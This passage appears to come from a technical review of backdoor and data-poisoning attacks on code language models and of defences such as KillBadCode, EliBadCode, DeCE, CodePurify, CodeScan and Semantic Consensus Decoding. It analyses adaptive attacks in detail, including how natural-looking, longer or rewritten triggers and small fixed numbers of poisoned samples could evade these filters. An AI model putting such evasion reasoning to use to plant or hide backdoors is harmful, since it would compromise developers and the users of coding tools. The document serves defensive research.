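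The mixed results from the two filters, activation clustering and KillBadCode, are not surprising, because both look for poisoned samples and this data contained none. DeCE limits what a model learns from samples to which it assigns very low probability, but thousands of ordinary samples that support a shortcut would hardly fall into that group. CodePurify may have done better because it replaces suspicious parts of an input, which doesn't depend on how the weakness arose.

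The first three defences involve training a new model, and Chen and colleagues tested each new model with the triggers they had found on the undefended one. The figures therefore show whether the old triggers still work. A new search on the model trained after activation clustering might find a different name that works just as well, so the fall from 37.7% to 23.6% doesn't prove this model is safer.

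The same problem is more serious for unlearning, because this defence trains the model on triggers found by EliBadCode's search, and Chen and colleagues used the same search to find the triggers for the test. They don't say that the two sets were identical, but their description suggests that they were at least largely the same. If so, the 1.9% shows that CodeBERT stopped responding to names it had been trained to ignore, an advantage that none of the other defences had.

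Chen and colleagues acknowledge the concern but reply that natural triggers come from the data rather than EliBadCode, that unlearning did better than methods that don't search for triggers, and that other search strategies also find effective triggers. The second reply repeats the result in question, and the third strengthens the concern, because it means there are more triggers for unlearning to miss. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that an attacker with an undiscovered trigger could succeed almost as often as before the repair. The experiment shows that unlearning can remove a known natural trigger with little loss of accuracy, but not whether the repaired model is less vulnerable overall. Finding out would require a new trigger search on the repaired model.

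### ScanNBT

To give unlearning more triggers to work on, Chen and colleagues developed ScanNBT. EliBadCode improves a single candidate step by step, so its best results are mostly variations of one name. ScanNBT restarts the search instead:

1. Start with random tokens from the allowed vocabulary.
2. Improve them with EliBadCode's search method, measuring the ASR after every step.
3. If the ASR has not improved for ten steps in a row, save the best trigger found so far.
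4. Remove that trigger's tokens from the allowed vocabulary and start again.

The researchers measured variety with two ratios. Distinct-1 is the number of different tokens in all the saved triggers divided by the total number of tokens, and Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring tokens. These are the results for names that make CodeBERT reclassify defective functions as sound:

| Method | ASR | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Time |
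|---|---|---|---|---|
| EliBadCode | 32.46% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 15 min 29 s |
| ScanNBT without restarts | 34.25% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 min 52 s |
| ScanNBT | 35.88% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 15 min 23 s |

ScanNBT was also slightly more effective on average in code search and summarisation. In code repair it found more varied triggers, but not consistently stronger ones.

The high variety is partly built in, because a token from one saved trigger can't appear in the next. The average ASR is more informative, because it remained as high as EliBadCode's even though banning the best tokens could have left ScanNBT with much weaker triggers. CodeBERT evidently responds to many unrelated names, which a few skewed tokens would not easily explain.

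Neither search is exhaustive. EliBadCode had earlier found a name with an ASR of 57.18% for the same model and target. In the comparison with ScanNBT, the researchers kept only EliBadCode triggers within ten percentage points of its best, so if 32.46% is their average ASR, the best can't have exceeded about 42%. Unless the test samples differed, one run of EliBadCode missed a much stronger trigger that another run found. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether unlearning with ScanNBT's larger set of triggers protects a model better.

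### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Trigger inversion treats an unusually effective trigger as a sign of poisoning. If clean models also have effective triggers, finding one doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) explain in *EX-RAY* that people should not use a model with a planted backdoor because it is malicious, while a natural weakness is often unavoidable and users can work around it if they know about it.

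A trigger's strength can help a defender tell whether it was planted. In the experiments on code models, planted triggers changed nearly every prediction, while the best natural one changed about 74%. Each unchanged prediction has a loss of at least 0.69, so the other 26% would keep the average loss at 0.18 or more, whereas a planted trigger can bring it close to zero. This difference may explain why Sun and colleagues had no false alarms when they ran EliBadCode on six clean models. But a name that fits the few samples used in the search may work much less often on other code, so a defender who measures the loss only on those samples could mistake a natural trigger for a planted one.

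Larger tests on other kinds of models show that such mistakes are common. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US government programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors. In nine of the twelve rounds analysed, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In one round, half of these wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11. This would fit Chen and colleagues' explanation, but Reese and colleagues note that the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset.

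Defenders also face a theoretical obstacle. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that planted backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes assumptions about the structure of the training data. For example, if a few hundred functions contain the same odd name and are all labelled "not defective", an attacker may have added them, or they may come from one carefully written project. The paper proposes assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A defender who relies on a trigger's strength makes a similar assumption about the model.

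Liu and colleagues' method, EX-RAY, identifies the internal features that distinguish the original class from the target class, then the features that the trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. On image models, adding EX-RAY to an existing detector removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms but made it miss up to 30% more of the planted backdoors.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into the search itself. The researchers poisoned a small language model that classifies film reviews, then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words of praise filled the top places, and the highest-ranked word from the real trigger came 830th. They then added a penalty for tokens that move the model's internal representation in the same direction as a real change of class, and the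 trigger word rose to second place.

Both methods should suit the triggers in code summarisation, where much of the effect seems to come from the target word itself. They may be less useful for defect detection, because the odd names that make CodeBERT misclassify code have no obvious connection with sound code and could look just like planted triggers. Neither team tested its method on code models.

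## How the defences fare against attackers who know them

Attackers can read how these defences work, and the code for KillBadCode, EliBadCode and DeCE is public. Yet most of the tests described so far used attacks that other researchers had designed earlier, without these defences in mind. Good results in such tests show that a defence stops known attacks, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it, may be harder to stop.

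### What a fair test requires

In a fair adaptive test, the attacker knows every step of the defence and its settings. The attacker also seriously tries to beat it by tuning the backdoor against the quantity the defence measures rather than a proxy for it.

The backdoor must also still work, because even a trigger that no filter can find is harmless if the model doesn't react to it. A test should therefore report the attack success rate (ASR) of the new backdoor both with and without the defence. If the ASR is low without the defence, the attacker had to weaken the backdoor to hide it, which counts in the defence's favour. The ASR with the defence shows whether the defence stopped the attack.

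A single successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but a defence that survives one attack may still fail against another. How much its survival shows depends largely on how hard the attacker tried, and developers who test their own defence have less reason than outsiders to look for its weak points.

Researchers also call AFRAIDOOR's triggers "adaptive", but in the different sense that they vary to suit each program. AFRAIDOOR was not aimed at any of the defences discussed here, so stopping it is not evidence that a defence can withstand an attacker who knows how the defence works.

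### KillBadCode and more natural triggers

KillBadCode discards training samples that contain tokens a 4-gram model finds unnatural, so an informed attacker would want a more natural trigger. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of choosing one. The first borrows a method from research on text to generate triggers that suit the surrounding code. The second picks the most natural-looking option from the small set of triggers that an existing attack, BadCode, already used. The last column for each test estimates how many poisoned samples the filter missed, assuming the usual poisoning rate of 1%:

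| Task | First test: recall | FPR | Missed | Second test: recall | FPR | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 95.67% | 9.15% | 9 | 96.55% | 12.23% | 8 |
| Clone detection | 100% | 5.32% | 0 | 93.64% | 7.45% | 57 |
| Code search | 94.06% | 5.99% | 150 | 94.31% | 6.32% | 143 |
| Code repair | 96.19% | 1.12% | 18 | 95.23% | 2.17% | 22 |
| Average | 96.48% | 5.40% | | 94.93% | 7.05% | |

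The second test builds on a version of BadCode for which KillBadCode's reported recall was 100% and its average false positive rate (FPR) was 5.0%. With the more natural triggers, recall was about five points lower and FPR about two points higher, so the filter still caught nearly all the poisoned samples.

These tests only partly meet the standard. The attacker knew that KillBadCode looks for unnatural code, but measured naturalness with CodeBERT, whereas KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model. The two models differ sharply in which tokens they rate as unusual, so a trigger that CodeBERT rates as natural may still stand out to the 4-gram model. The results show that KillBadCode withstands an attacker who tries to make triggers look natural in general, but they don't show how it would perform against one who designs triggers around the score it calculates.

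The triggers also can't have varied much. KillBadCode selects only ten tokens, so a recall of about 95% means nearly all the poisoned samples shared those tokens.

Sun and colleagues report no ASR for either test, so it is unclear whether working backdoors survived the filter. The more natural triggers may have made poor backdoors even without the filter, or they may have made effective ones that survived because the filter missed enough of the poisoned samples.

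Experiments without a defence show that the second possibility is realistic. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the same code-repair dataset, or about 47 samples. CodeBERT's ASR ranged from 33% to 61% depending on the trigger, and CodeT5's from almost zero to 91%. KillBadCode missed roughly 20 samples in this task, fewer than Yang and colleagues used in any experiment, so the backdoor may not have survived. Retraining a model on the filtered data and measuring its ASR would show whether it did.

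### Very common tokens as triggers

An attacker could also try to avoid detection by using a token that is common in ordinary code as the trigger. Sun and colleagues argue that such a trigger would be weak, because the token also appears in many clean samples with many different outputs.

A simple calculation for a task with two labels shows the effect. Suppose that a share π of the training samples is poisoned and that a share *q* consists of clean samples that happen to contain the same token. If a fraction *b* of those clean samples already have the attacker's label, then the share of all samples with the token that have this label is

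$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{token}) = \frac{\pi + qb}{\pi + q}$$

For a token that never occurs in clean code, *q* is zero and the share is 100%, so the token predicts the label perfectly. If a token occurs in 61% of the clean samples, half of which have the target label, and 1% of the data is poisoned, the share is about 51%, and the token is almost useless for predicting the label.

The figure of 61% comes from Sun and colleagues' example, a token that appears in 61.48% of the functions in the Python code-search dataset. They found that it was a weaker trigger than a rare token. They also cite their earlier paper on BadCode, where they found that attacks became less effective as the trigger token became more frequent.

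This is evidence for a trade-off, but it comes from one research group and, in the KillBadCode paper, from a single pair of tokens in one task. The two tokens are close to opposite extremes of frequency, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a trigger weakens as it becomes more common.

The argument also applies only to single tokens. A whole statement may be rare even if each of its tokens is common. The randomly generated dead statements in KillBadCode's main tests planted backdoors with an ASR of 100% in defect detection, clone detection and code repair. KillBadCode detected those samples, but the backdoors would have worked if it had not.

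Sun and colleagues acknowledge that KillBadCode does not cover triggers outside the code, such as those in comments. They suggest combining it with defences designed for ordinary text, but have not tested this. An attacker who knows the defence would also know about this gap, which the argument about common tokens does not address.

### EliBadCode and longer triggers

EliBadCode searches a finished model for a trigger of up to five tokens, then trains the model to ignore what it finds. In their one adaptive test, Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows this limit and uses a longer trigger. These are the results after repair, with average normalized rank (ANR) for code search:

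| Trigger length | Defect detection: ASR | Clone detection: ASR | Code search: ANR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.24% | 6.34% | 25.52 |
| 7 tokens | 2.07% | 7.57% | 24.35 |
| 10 tokens | 4.84% | 9.16% | 22.47 |

The defence weakens steadily but only slightly as the trigger gets longer. In defect detection, the number of defective functions that the repaired model misclassified rose from about 3 to 61 out of 1,255. Ordinary performance hardly changed in any task.

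Sun and colleagues concede that an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.16% may be enough for a successful attack, but argue that ten-token names are very rare and that developers would easily recognise them as abnormal.

The test meets the first requirement because the attacker knows and exploits one of the defence's settings, but it is a mild challenge. Each longer trigger begins with the same characters as the shorter ones, so the search could succeed by finding that common part. Sun and colleagues themselves attribute the result to recovering an effective part of the trigger. The adaptive attack was also easier to stop than AFRAIDOOR, which was not designed to defeat EliBadCode but kept an ASR of 14% to 16% in clone detection in their main experiments.

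They also don't report how well the longer triggers worked before the repair, or whether EliBadCode still recognised the models as poisoned. If it didn't, a defender might assume the models were clean and never repair them.

### Assumptions that EliBadCode's test leaves alone

An adaptive attacker would look for the assumptions a defence depends on. For EliBadCode, Sun and colleagues make an assumption about trigger length and, among other things, assume that a model contains only one backdoor. None of their experiments includes a model with two.

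They tested only triggers in names, on the grounds that inserted statements are easy to notice.

The search also relies on the assumptions that a fragment of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor and that the trigger works almost anywhere in the code. The adaptive test does not challenge either assumption.

Sun and colleagues' points about long names and inserted statements both depend on somebody noticing the trigger. That would help a team that reviews its own training data, but EliBadCode's defender receives a finished model and never sees the poisoned samples. The defender's first chance to notice a trigger is when an attacker submits one.

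*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, a December 2025 study led by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested how well people spot triggers. Two groups of ten people with a background in computer science looked for poisoned samples, and each group decided by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the samples with inserted dead code, but only 50% and 67% of those with a short token added to a name. About half of the samples they flagged for the added token were clean.

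This supports Sun and colleagues' view of inserted statements, at least when someone is looking for them. It is less reassuring about names, although a ten-token name would be easier to notice than the short token in this study. The percentages also seem to be based on only a dozen poisoned samples for each kind of trigger.

### CodePurify and DeCE

Neither the CodePurify paper nor the DeCE paper contains an adaptive experiment.

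CodePurify replaces the most suspicious identifier or statement in incoming code. Mu and colleagues tested it only against four existing kinds of trigger, unchanged from the papers that introduced them. They left out a fifth kind, in which a language model writes a statement to suit each program, because it requires manual work. CodeDetector handled that kind worst in its developers' tests, so leaving it out may have made CodePurify's task easier.

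Mu and colleagues look for triggers in single identifiers and statements because existing attacks mostly use these. This is sensible against current attacks, but an attacker who knows the design has no reason to use only those triggers. The researchers write that their method may inspire more advanced attacks, which would in turn lead to better defences.

DeCE limits how much a model learns from outputs it considers very unlikely. Yang and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on it in one paragraph. They suggest that an attacker might poison a larger share of the data, which could disrupt the early phase of training, when the model learns mainly from clean samples. They add that this would make the dataset look irregular and increase the risk of discovery.

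Both parts of this argument are conjecture, though other experiments are relevant to them. DeCE worked at poisoning rates of up to 5% in Yang and colleagues' main tests, but did little at 6% in the GUARD team's very small test. Neither result shows the poisoning rate at which DeCE would fail.

The idea that heavy poisoning is noticeable has better support, since heavy poisoning produced suspiciously high test scores in Le and colleagues' experiments. KillBadCode also kept its full recall at high poisoning rates, at least with a simple trigger. A defender could therefore filter the data and then train with DeCE, but Yang and colleagues did not test this combination against an attacker who expects it.

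### Older defences against rewritten code

The Huazhong study also provides an independent test of four defences, using triggers made by rewriting code into an equivalent form. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data and measured how many poisoned samples each defence caught. The defences were activation clustering, spectral signatures, BadActs and DAN. The last two compare a sample's activity inside the model with that of clean samples.

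| Method | CodeT5: recall, dead code | CodeT5: recall, rewritten code | CodeT5: FPR, rewritten code | StarCoder: recall, dead code | StarCoder: recall, rewritten code | StarCoder: FPR, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 40.00% | 16.07% | 23.20% | 100% | 48.40% | 26.47% |
| Spectral signatures | 43.60% | 19.47% | 4.10% | 23.20% | 30.27% | 3.26% |
| BadActs | 51.63% | 16.93% | 3.94% | 62.43% | 2.40% | 4.68% |
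| DAN | 73.21% | 21.07% | 3.73% | 62.40% | 3.47% | 4.63% |

On average, the four methods caught 18% of the rewritten samples and 52% of the samples with dead code when used with CodeT5, and 21% and 62% with StarCoder. In three of the eight cases, recall for rewritten code was lower than the false positive rate, so discarding samples at random would have worked better.

StarCoder is one exception to this pattern. With that model, spectral signatures caught more of the rewritten samples than of those with dead code. The method caught about nine times as many rewritten samples as random selection would have, but it would still leave more than two-thirds of the poisoned samples in the data.

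A third model, CodeBERT, gave similar results, but the paper describes them inconsistently. According to the abstract, recall was 25.13% lower for rewritten code than for other triggers, but according to the results section, recall for rewritten code was at most 25.13%.

The researchers did not tune their triggers against any of the four methods, so this was not an adaptive test. It shows that these methods can fail against an unfamiliar trigger even when the attacker does not try to evade them.

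The study did not include KillBadCode, EliBadCode, CodePurify or DeCE, so what follows is inferred from how they work. KillBadCode and EliBadCode would probably do badly, since the first looks for unusual tokens and the second for names. DeCE may be less affected, since it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like.

### Rewriting the data in a standard form

If the trigger is an unusual way of writing something, a defender can try to remove it by rewriting all the code in a standard style before training. The Huazhong researchers tested this on a CodeBERT defect detector, using a trigger based on one kind of construct. These are the ASRs at three poisoning rates:

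| Rule applied to the code | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32% | 89.09% | 93.72% |
| Standardise the trigger's construct, in a different form | 5.21% | 7.15% | 8.99% |
| Standardise an unrelated construct | 86.15% | 88.95% | 93.60% |
| Standardise the trigger's construct, in the trigger's form | 96.55% | 99.23% | 99.98% |

A rule that standardised the construct used as the trigger removed most of the backdoor without reducing accuracy, while a rule for another construct had no effect. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to standardise many constructs and hope that one of the rules covers it.

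The researchers say the rule in the last row strengthens the backdoor by spreading the trigger through the dataset. But the rule would also put the trigger into many clean functions that keep their correct labels, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, as happens with very common tokens. They do not resolve this conflict, so the apparent danger of choosing the wrong standard form needs confirmation.

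Asking a language model to rewrite the code avoids having to choose the rules. The researchers gave ten models 100 poisoned samples of each kind and counted how often the trigger disappeared. For rewritten code, the models removed between 48% of triggers (the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) and 77% (the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3). The paper calls the 14-billion-parameter model the most effective defence, but by the paper's own figures it was the least effective. Larger models were not consistently better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 removed 71% of these triggers, and the 72-billion-parameter version 66%.

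The method removes 63% of triggers on average. If 5% of a dataset were poisoned, nearly 2% of the samples would still have a working trigger, and attacks often succeed at that poisoning rate. The researchers did not retrain a model on the rewritten code, so the effect on the attack success rate is unknown. They also consider the method too slow and expensive for datasets with millions of samples.

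## Whether the defences scale to large code models

Most of the experiments used models with 125 to 350 million parameters, far smaller than the generative models, known as code LLMs, that many programmers now use. KillBadCode, EliBadCode and DeCE were each tested on at least one code LLM, but none with more than 7 billion parameters. Mu and colleagues tested CodePurify only on CodeBERT and CodeT5.

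### Tests on code LLMs

KillBadCode filters training data without using the model that will be trained on it, so the model's size should not affect how many poisoned samples KillBadCode finds. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder-1B on the filtered data for defect detection. Averaged over the five poisoning strategies, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.14% without the filter and 57.36% with it. The same model trained on clean data had an ASR of 57.79%, so the filter removed almost the whole backdoor. For each strategy, the ASRs of the filtered and clean versions differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

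To test EliBadCode, Sun and colleagues planted a backdoor in StarCoderBase-1B with the CodePoisoner attack, which replaces function names. After the repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.87% in defect detection and 5.17% in clone detection. In code search, the average normalized rank (ANR) of triggered code rose from 10.23 to 26.36. These results are close to those for the smaller models.

The result for defect detection again suggests over-correction. In the KillBadCode experiments, clean StarCoder-1B had an ASR of 59.12% when the trigger was a renamed variable, far above the 2.87% left by EliBadCode. ONION left an ASR of 53.05%, which Sun and colleagues count as much worse than EliBadCode's result. But that is also below the clean model's ASR, so ONION may have removed this backdoor's whole effect. As before, the comparison is only approximate because the clean-model baseline comes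 from a different paper.

StarCoderBase-1B was also a poor clone detector. Its F1 score after repair was 70.18%, compared with 96% to 97% for the three smaller models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how EliBadCode would work on a code LLM that performs well.

*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* covers the largest models. Yang and colleagues trained CodeGeeX (6 billion parameters), DeepSeekCoder (6.7 billion) and CodeLlama (7 billion) on Lyra, with 5% of its 1,600 training samples poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 90% and 99.5%. With the paper's defence, DeCE, it was 0% for all three models and triggers, and BLEU fell by less than one point. However, the attacks used only 80 poisoned samples, and the dataset is tiny by the standards of code LLMs.

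They also trained CodeLlama on the 15,800 samples of CodeHarmony and tested it on the HumanEval programming problems:

| CodeLlama-7B | Problems solved at the first attempt | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 32.93% | n/a |
| Trained on poisoned data | 26.83% | 63.41% |
| Trained on poisoned data with DeCE | 31.71% | 1.22% |

Poisoning made this model noticeably worse at ordinary programming, and DeCE restored most of the lost performance. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between the clean and defended models is two problems.

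Even 7 billion parameters is small for a current code model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, which presents a newer defence called CodeScan, leaves out Qwen3-Coder because its smallest version has 30 billion. Many programmers use tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which rely largely on models whose sizes and weights are not public.

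### Filtering much larger datasets

KillBadCode took 43 minutes to check the 251,820 Python functions in the code-search dataset. At the same rate, it would need about 119 days for a billion functions:

$$\frac{10^9}{251{,}820} \times 43 \text{ minutes} \approx 171{,}000 \text{ minutes}$$

KillBadCode scores each function separately and then adds up the results for each token, so the work could be split across 120 machines and finished in about a day.

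The false positives are a bigger problem. At KillBadCode's average false positive rate of 6.12% in code search, the filter would discard about 61 million clean functions out of a billion. Depending on the trigger, the number could range from 11 million to 203 million. The filter removes every function that contains one of ten tokens, so even if a developer can spare that much data, the model might see hardly any examples of a particular library or naming style.

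These figures hold only if the filter still finds the trigger, and whether it does depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. All of KillBadCode's tests used poisoning rates of at least 1%. In a dataset of a billion functions, a 1% rate would mean 10 million poisoned samples, far more than an attacker is likely to need.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. The trigger made the models produce meaningless text, so a backdoor that inserts a particular flaw into code might need a different number of documents.

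In the DeCE experiments, the number of poisoned samples predicts the attack success rate (ASR) better than the poisoning rate does. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of Lyra, or 16 samples, CodeBERT's ASR was at most 16%. When they poisoned 0.1% of the much larger Bugs2Fix dataset, or about 47 samples, its ASR was at least 33%. The tasks and triggers also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

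The same paper reports that models that perform better on clean data tend to be more vulnerable. With those 16 poisoned samples and a single inserted word as the trigger, the ASR was about 1% for CodeBERT, 45% for CodeGen and 62% for CodeT5p. The pattern didn't hold everywhere, since with 0.1% of Bugs2Fix poisoned and a changed function name as the trigger, the ASR was 61% for CodeBERT and 1% for CodeT5p.

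If 250 poisoned samples are enough to backdoor a model, the poisoning rate in a training set of a billion functions is 0.000025%. If KillBadCode still caught all 250 and its false positive rate stayed at 6.12%, it would discard about 245,000 clean functions for every poisoned one, compared with about six at the 1% poisoning rate in its code-search tests. Nobody could check that many discarded functions by hand for signs of an attack.

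KillBadCode would probably not catch them, however. It flags the ten tokens whose removal lowers the cross-entropy most, added up over the whole dataset. Suppose that the trigger occurs in *m* poisoned samples and that removing it lowers the cross-entropy by an average of *d* in each. Suppose also that the dataset has *N* functions and that the tenth-highest ordinary token contributes an average of *c* per function. The trigger gets onto the list only if

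$$m\,d > N\,c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{N} > \frac{c}{d}$$

Below a minimum poisoning rate, the totals for ordinary tokens exceed the trigger's total and the filter misses every poisoned sample. This minimum depends on the trigger and on how predictable the ordinary code is, but hardly on the size of the dataset. The tests show only that it was below 1% for the triggers they used. If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, their share of a large enough dataset will always fall below the minimum.

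Checking a smaller sample would not help. Sun and colleagues found that KillBadCode worked well on 1,000 functions, but about ten of those would have been poisoned. With one poisoned function in four million, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

Spectral signatures have a similar problem. When one sample in four million is poisoned, Tran and colleagues' guarantee would apply only if the averages of the poisoned and clean samples were about 4,900 standard deviations apart, compared with 24 when 1% of samples are poisoned.

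A near-constant number of poisoned samples also helps the defender, who doesn't have to find all of them. If a filter caught 95% of 250 poisoned samples, only 12 or 13 would remain, and the attacker would have to plant about 5,000 for 250 to survive. This would make attacks on large datasets considerably harder, but the filter would need high recall at very low poisoning rates, which none of the filters described here has shown.

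DeCE does not need to find rare samples because it applies the same loss to all the data. But its strength grows with the number of passes through the dataset, and developers of large models often make only one or a few. The protection would therefore stay close to its weakest level throughout even a very long training run.

### Memory and access to the weights

EliBadCode has to hold the whole model and its intermediate results in memory. Sun and colleagues' server reached its memory limit at 30 clean samples, even though their main models had at most 220 million parameters. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes for the weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. The server's two V100 graphics cards have at most 64 gigabytes in total, which would leave at most about 4 gigabytes for intermediate results.

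A defender can get around the limit on samples by processing them in small batches and averaging the gradients, which takes longer but needs less memory. Newer training methods also need less memory. Yang and colleagues trained every weight of CodeLlama-7B on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card with the BAdam optimiser. Sun and colleagues suggest repairing larger models with LoRA, a common technique that trains a few additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

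The search also becomes slower as models grow. It took 26 minutes on a defect detector based on CodeT5, which has 220 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 30 billion would take about 60 hours on the same hardware. That would be practical for a company that deploys such a model, especially with newer graphics cards.

CodePurify doesn't need the model's weights, but the computation it requires rises quickly with the length of the input. A file ten times as long requires about ten times as many runs of the model, each on ten times as much code. Most of its tests used single functions, whereas code LLMs often receive entire files or several files at once, and a coding agent makes many such requests during one task.

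Customers of a commercial coding tool can't obtain the model's weights, so having large amounts of memory doesn't help them. Searching a smaller copy is unreliable, as Chen and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 showed. Customers also don't control the training, so only the provider can use EliBadCode, KillBadCode or DeCE.

### Searching for an unknown output

Even with full access, EliBadCode's search doesn't transfer easily to a model that writes code, because the defender has to name a target output before searching for its trigger. A defect detector has only two labels to try, but a generator can produce any sequence of tokens. If it has a vocabulary of *V* tokens and the attacker's code is *k* tokens long, the number of possible targets is

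$$V^k$$

With CodeBERT's vocabulary and a target of only five tokens, this is about 3 × 10²³.

For code search, where the target is a single word, EliBadCode looks for the trigger and the target together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* cites evidence that this joint search fails on large language models because the loss oscillates and the search doesn't converge.

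BAIT, an earlier method for general language models, searches only for the attacker's target output. Because these models write one token at a time, a backdoored model that has produced the first token of the target often continues with the rest even without the trigger. The defender can therefore append each token in the vocabulary to some ordinary prompts and look for one that always leads to the same continuation. For a target of *k* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this reduces the search from *V*ᵏ possible outputs to *V* first tokens.

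BAIT works poorly on code. Even when the researchers gave it the correct first token, it recovered the attacker's code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models. The same malicious code may contain different variable names each time, so BAIT gets different continuations. Ordinary code can also be so repetitive that BAIT may flag it as the attacker's output. A list of the months, for example, continues in the same way after almost any prompt.

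CodeScan deals with both problems by comparing the structure of the code. It comes from the University of Connecticut and Visa Research, so it is not the work of a Chinese group. The defender chooses a type of vulnerability to look for and collects 20 harmless prompts that lead up to the relevant part of a program. CodeScan then works as follows:

1. Add one candidate token to all 20 prompts and let the model continue each of them for up to 60 tokens.
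2. Convert each line into a syntax tree and replace names, constants and arguments with placeholders.
3. Group the continuations line by line according to their structure. If one group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next, follow only that group to the next line.
4. If no group stands out in this way, calculate the entropy of the group sizes, where *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations in group *i* and *K* is the number of groups:

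$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

5. If *H* is more than 85% of its maximum, log₂ *K*, stop and keep the code that the continuations had in common up to that point. Otherwise, follow the two largest groups.
6. Ask another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the shared code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, classify the scanned model as poisoned. If not, try the next token.

The sixth step separates malicious code from harmless repetitive code. For example, fourteen continuations that list the months would form a dominant group, but GPT-5 mini should not flag them.

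The main tests used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with 7 billion parameters each, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Half of the poisoned models had a backdoor, while the other half wrote vulnerable code without needing a trigger. The researchers set a limit of six hours per model. They also tested BAIT, BAIT with GPT-5 mini as an additional check, and GPT-5 mini without the structural comparison. The F1 scores are for cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and servers that accept connections on every network interface:

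| Method | F1 for the three vulnerabilities | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 70.37% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 0.38, 0.28, 0.27 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 11.11% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 7.41% | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and correctly identified the malicious code in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 24% at 95% confidence.

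GPT-5 mini alone was nearly as accurate, so the structural comparison mainly saves time and money. But if this baseline had found nothing within six hours, the researchers gave it the correct first token, which a real defender doesn't know.

The researchers also included six larger models with 14 to 34 billion parameters, bringing the total to 117. All six had backdoors, so they provide no evidence about false alarms at that size. They are still the largest code models in any defence experiment discussed here.

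CodeScan depends heavily on the model that judges the code. When the prompt named the vulnerability, GPT-5 mini detected it in 98% of snippets rewritten to evade GPT-4, while GPT-4 detected it in 23%. An attacker with a stronger model than the defender's might therefore evade the scan. In one test, though, CodeScan still found the attacker's code after it had been rewritten to evade GPT-5.

A clean result from CodeScan covers only the vulnerabilities that the defender chose, and in the experiments it meant that the tool had found nothing in six hours. CodeScan doesn't remove the backdoor, but it needs no weights or training data, so a customer could use it on a commercial model if the service allows enough requests.

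### Defences that act on the prompt or the internal representation

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (SCD) protects a generative model while it is in use, without needing a list of possible targets. Its developers work at Zhejiang University and Nantong University, and two of them, Guang Yang and Xiang Chen, also worked on DeCE. They designed SCD for models that write Verilog. An undetected backdoor in Verilog code could be especially serious because a manufacturer can't patch a flaw in a finished chip.

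SCD assumes that the trigger is in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit has to do, such as a request for tidy code. It treats a specification *x* as a combination of functional requirements *s* and other wording *e*. An extractor, written here as *E*, should then return the same requirements with or without the trigger *t*:

$$x = s \oplus e \qquad\qquad E(x \oplus t) = E(x) = s$$

The extractor is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 9,600 examples, starting from 100 that two Verilog engineers had annotated by hand. For each new token, SCD compares the code model's predictions given the full specification with its predictions given only the functional requirements. If they differ sharply, SCD gives more weight to the predictions based on the requirements. This preserves more of the user's wording than deleting everything except the requirements.

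The tests used CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters, and three existing attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 2.16% on one Verilog benchmark and to 1.39% on another. The models solved about as many tasks as before, and in some cases more.

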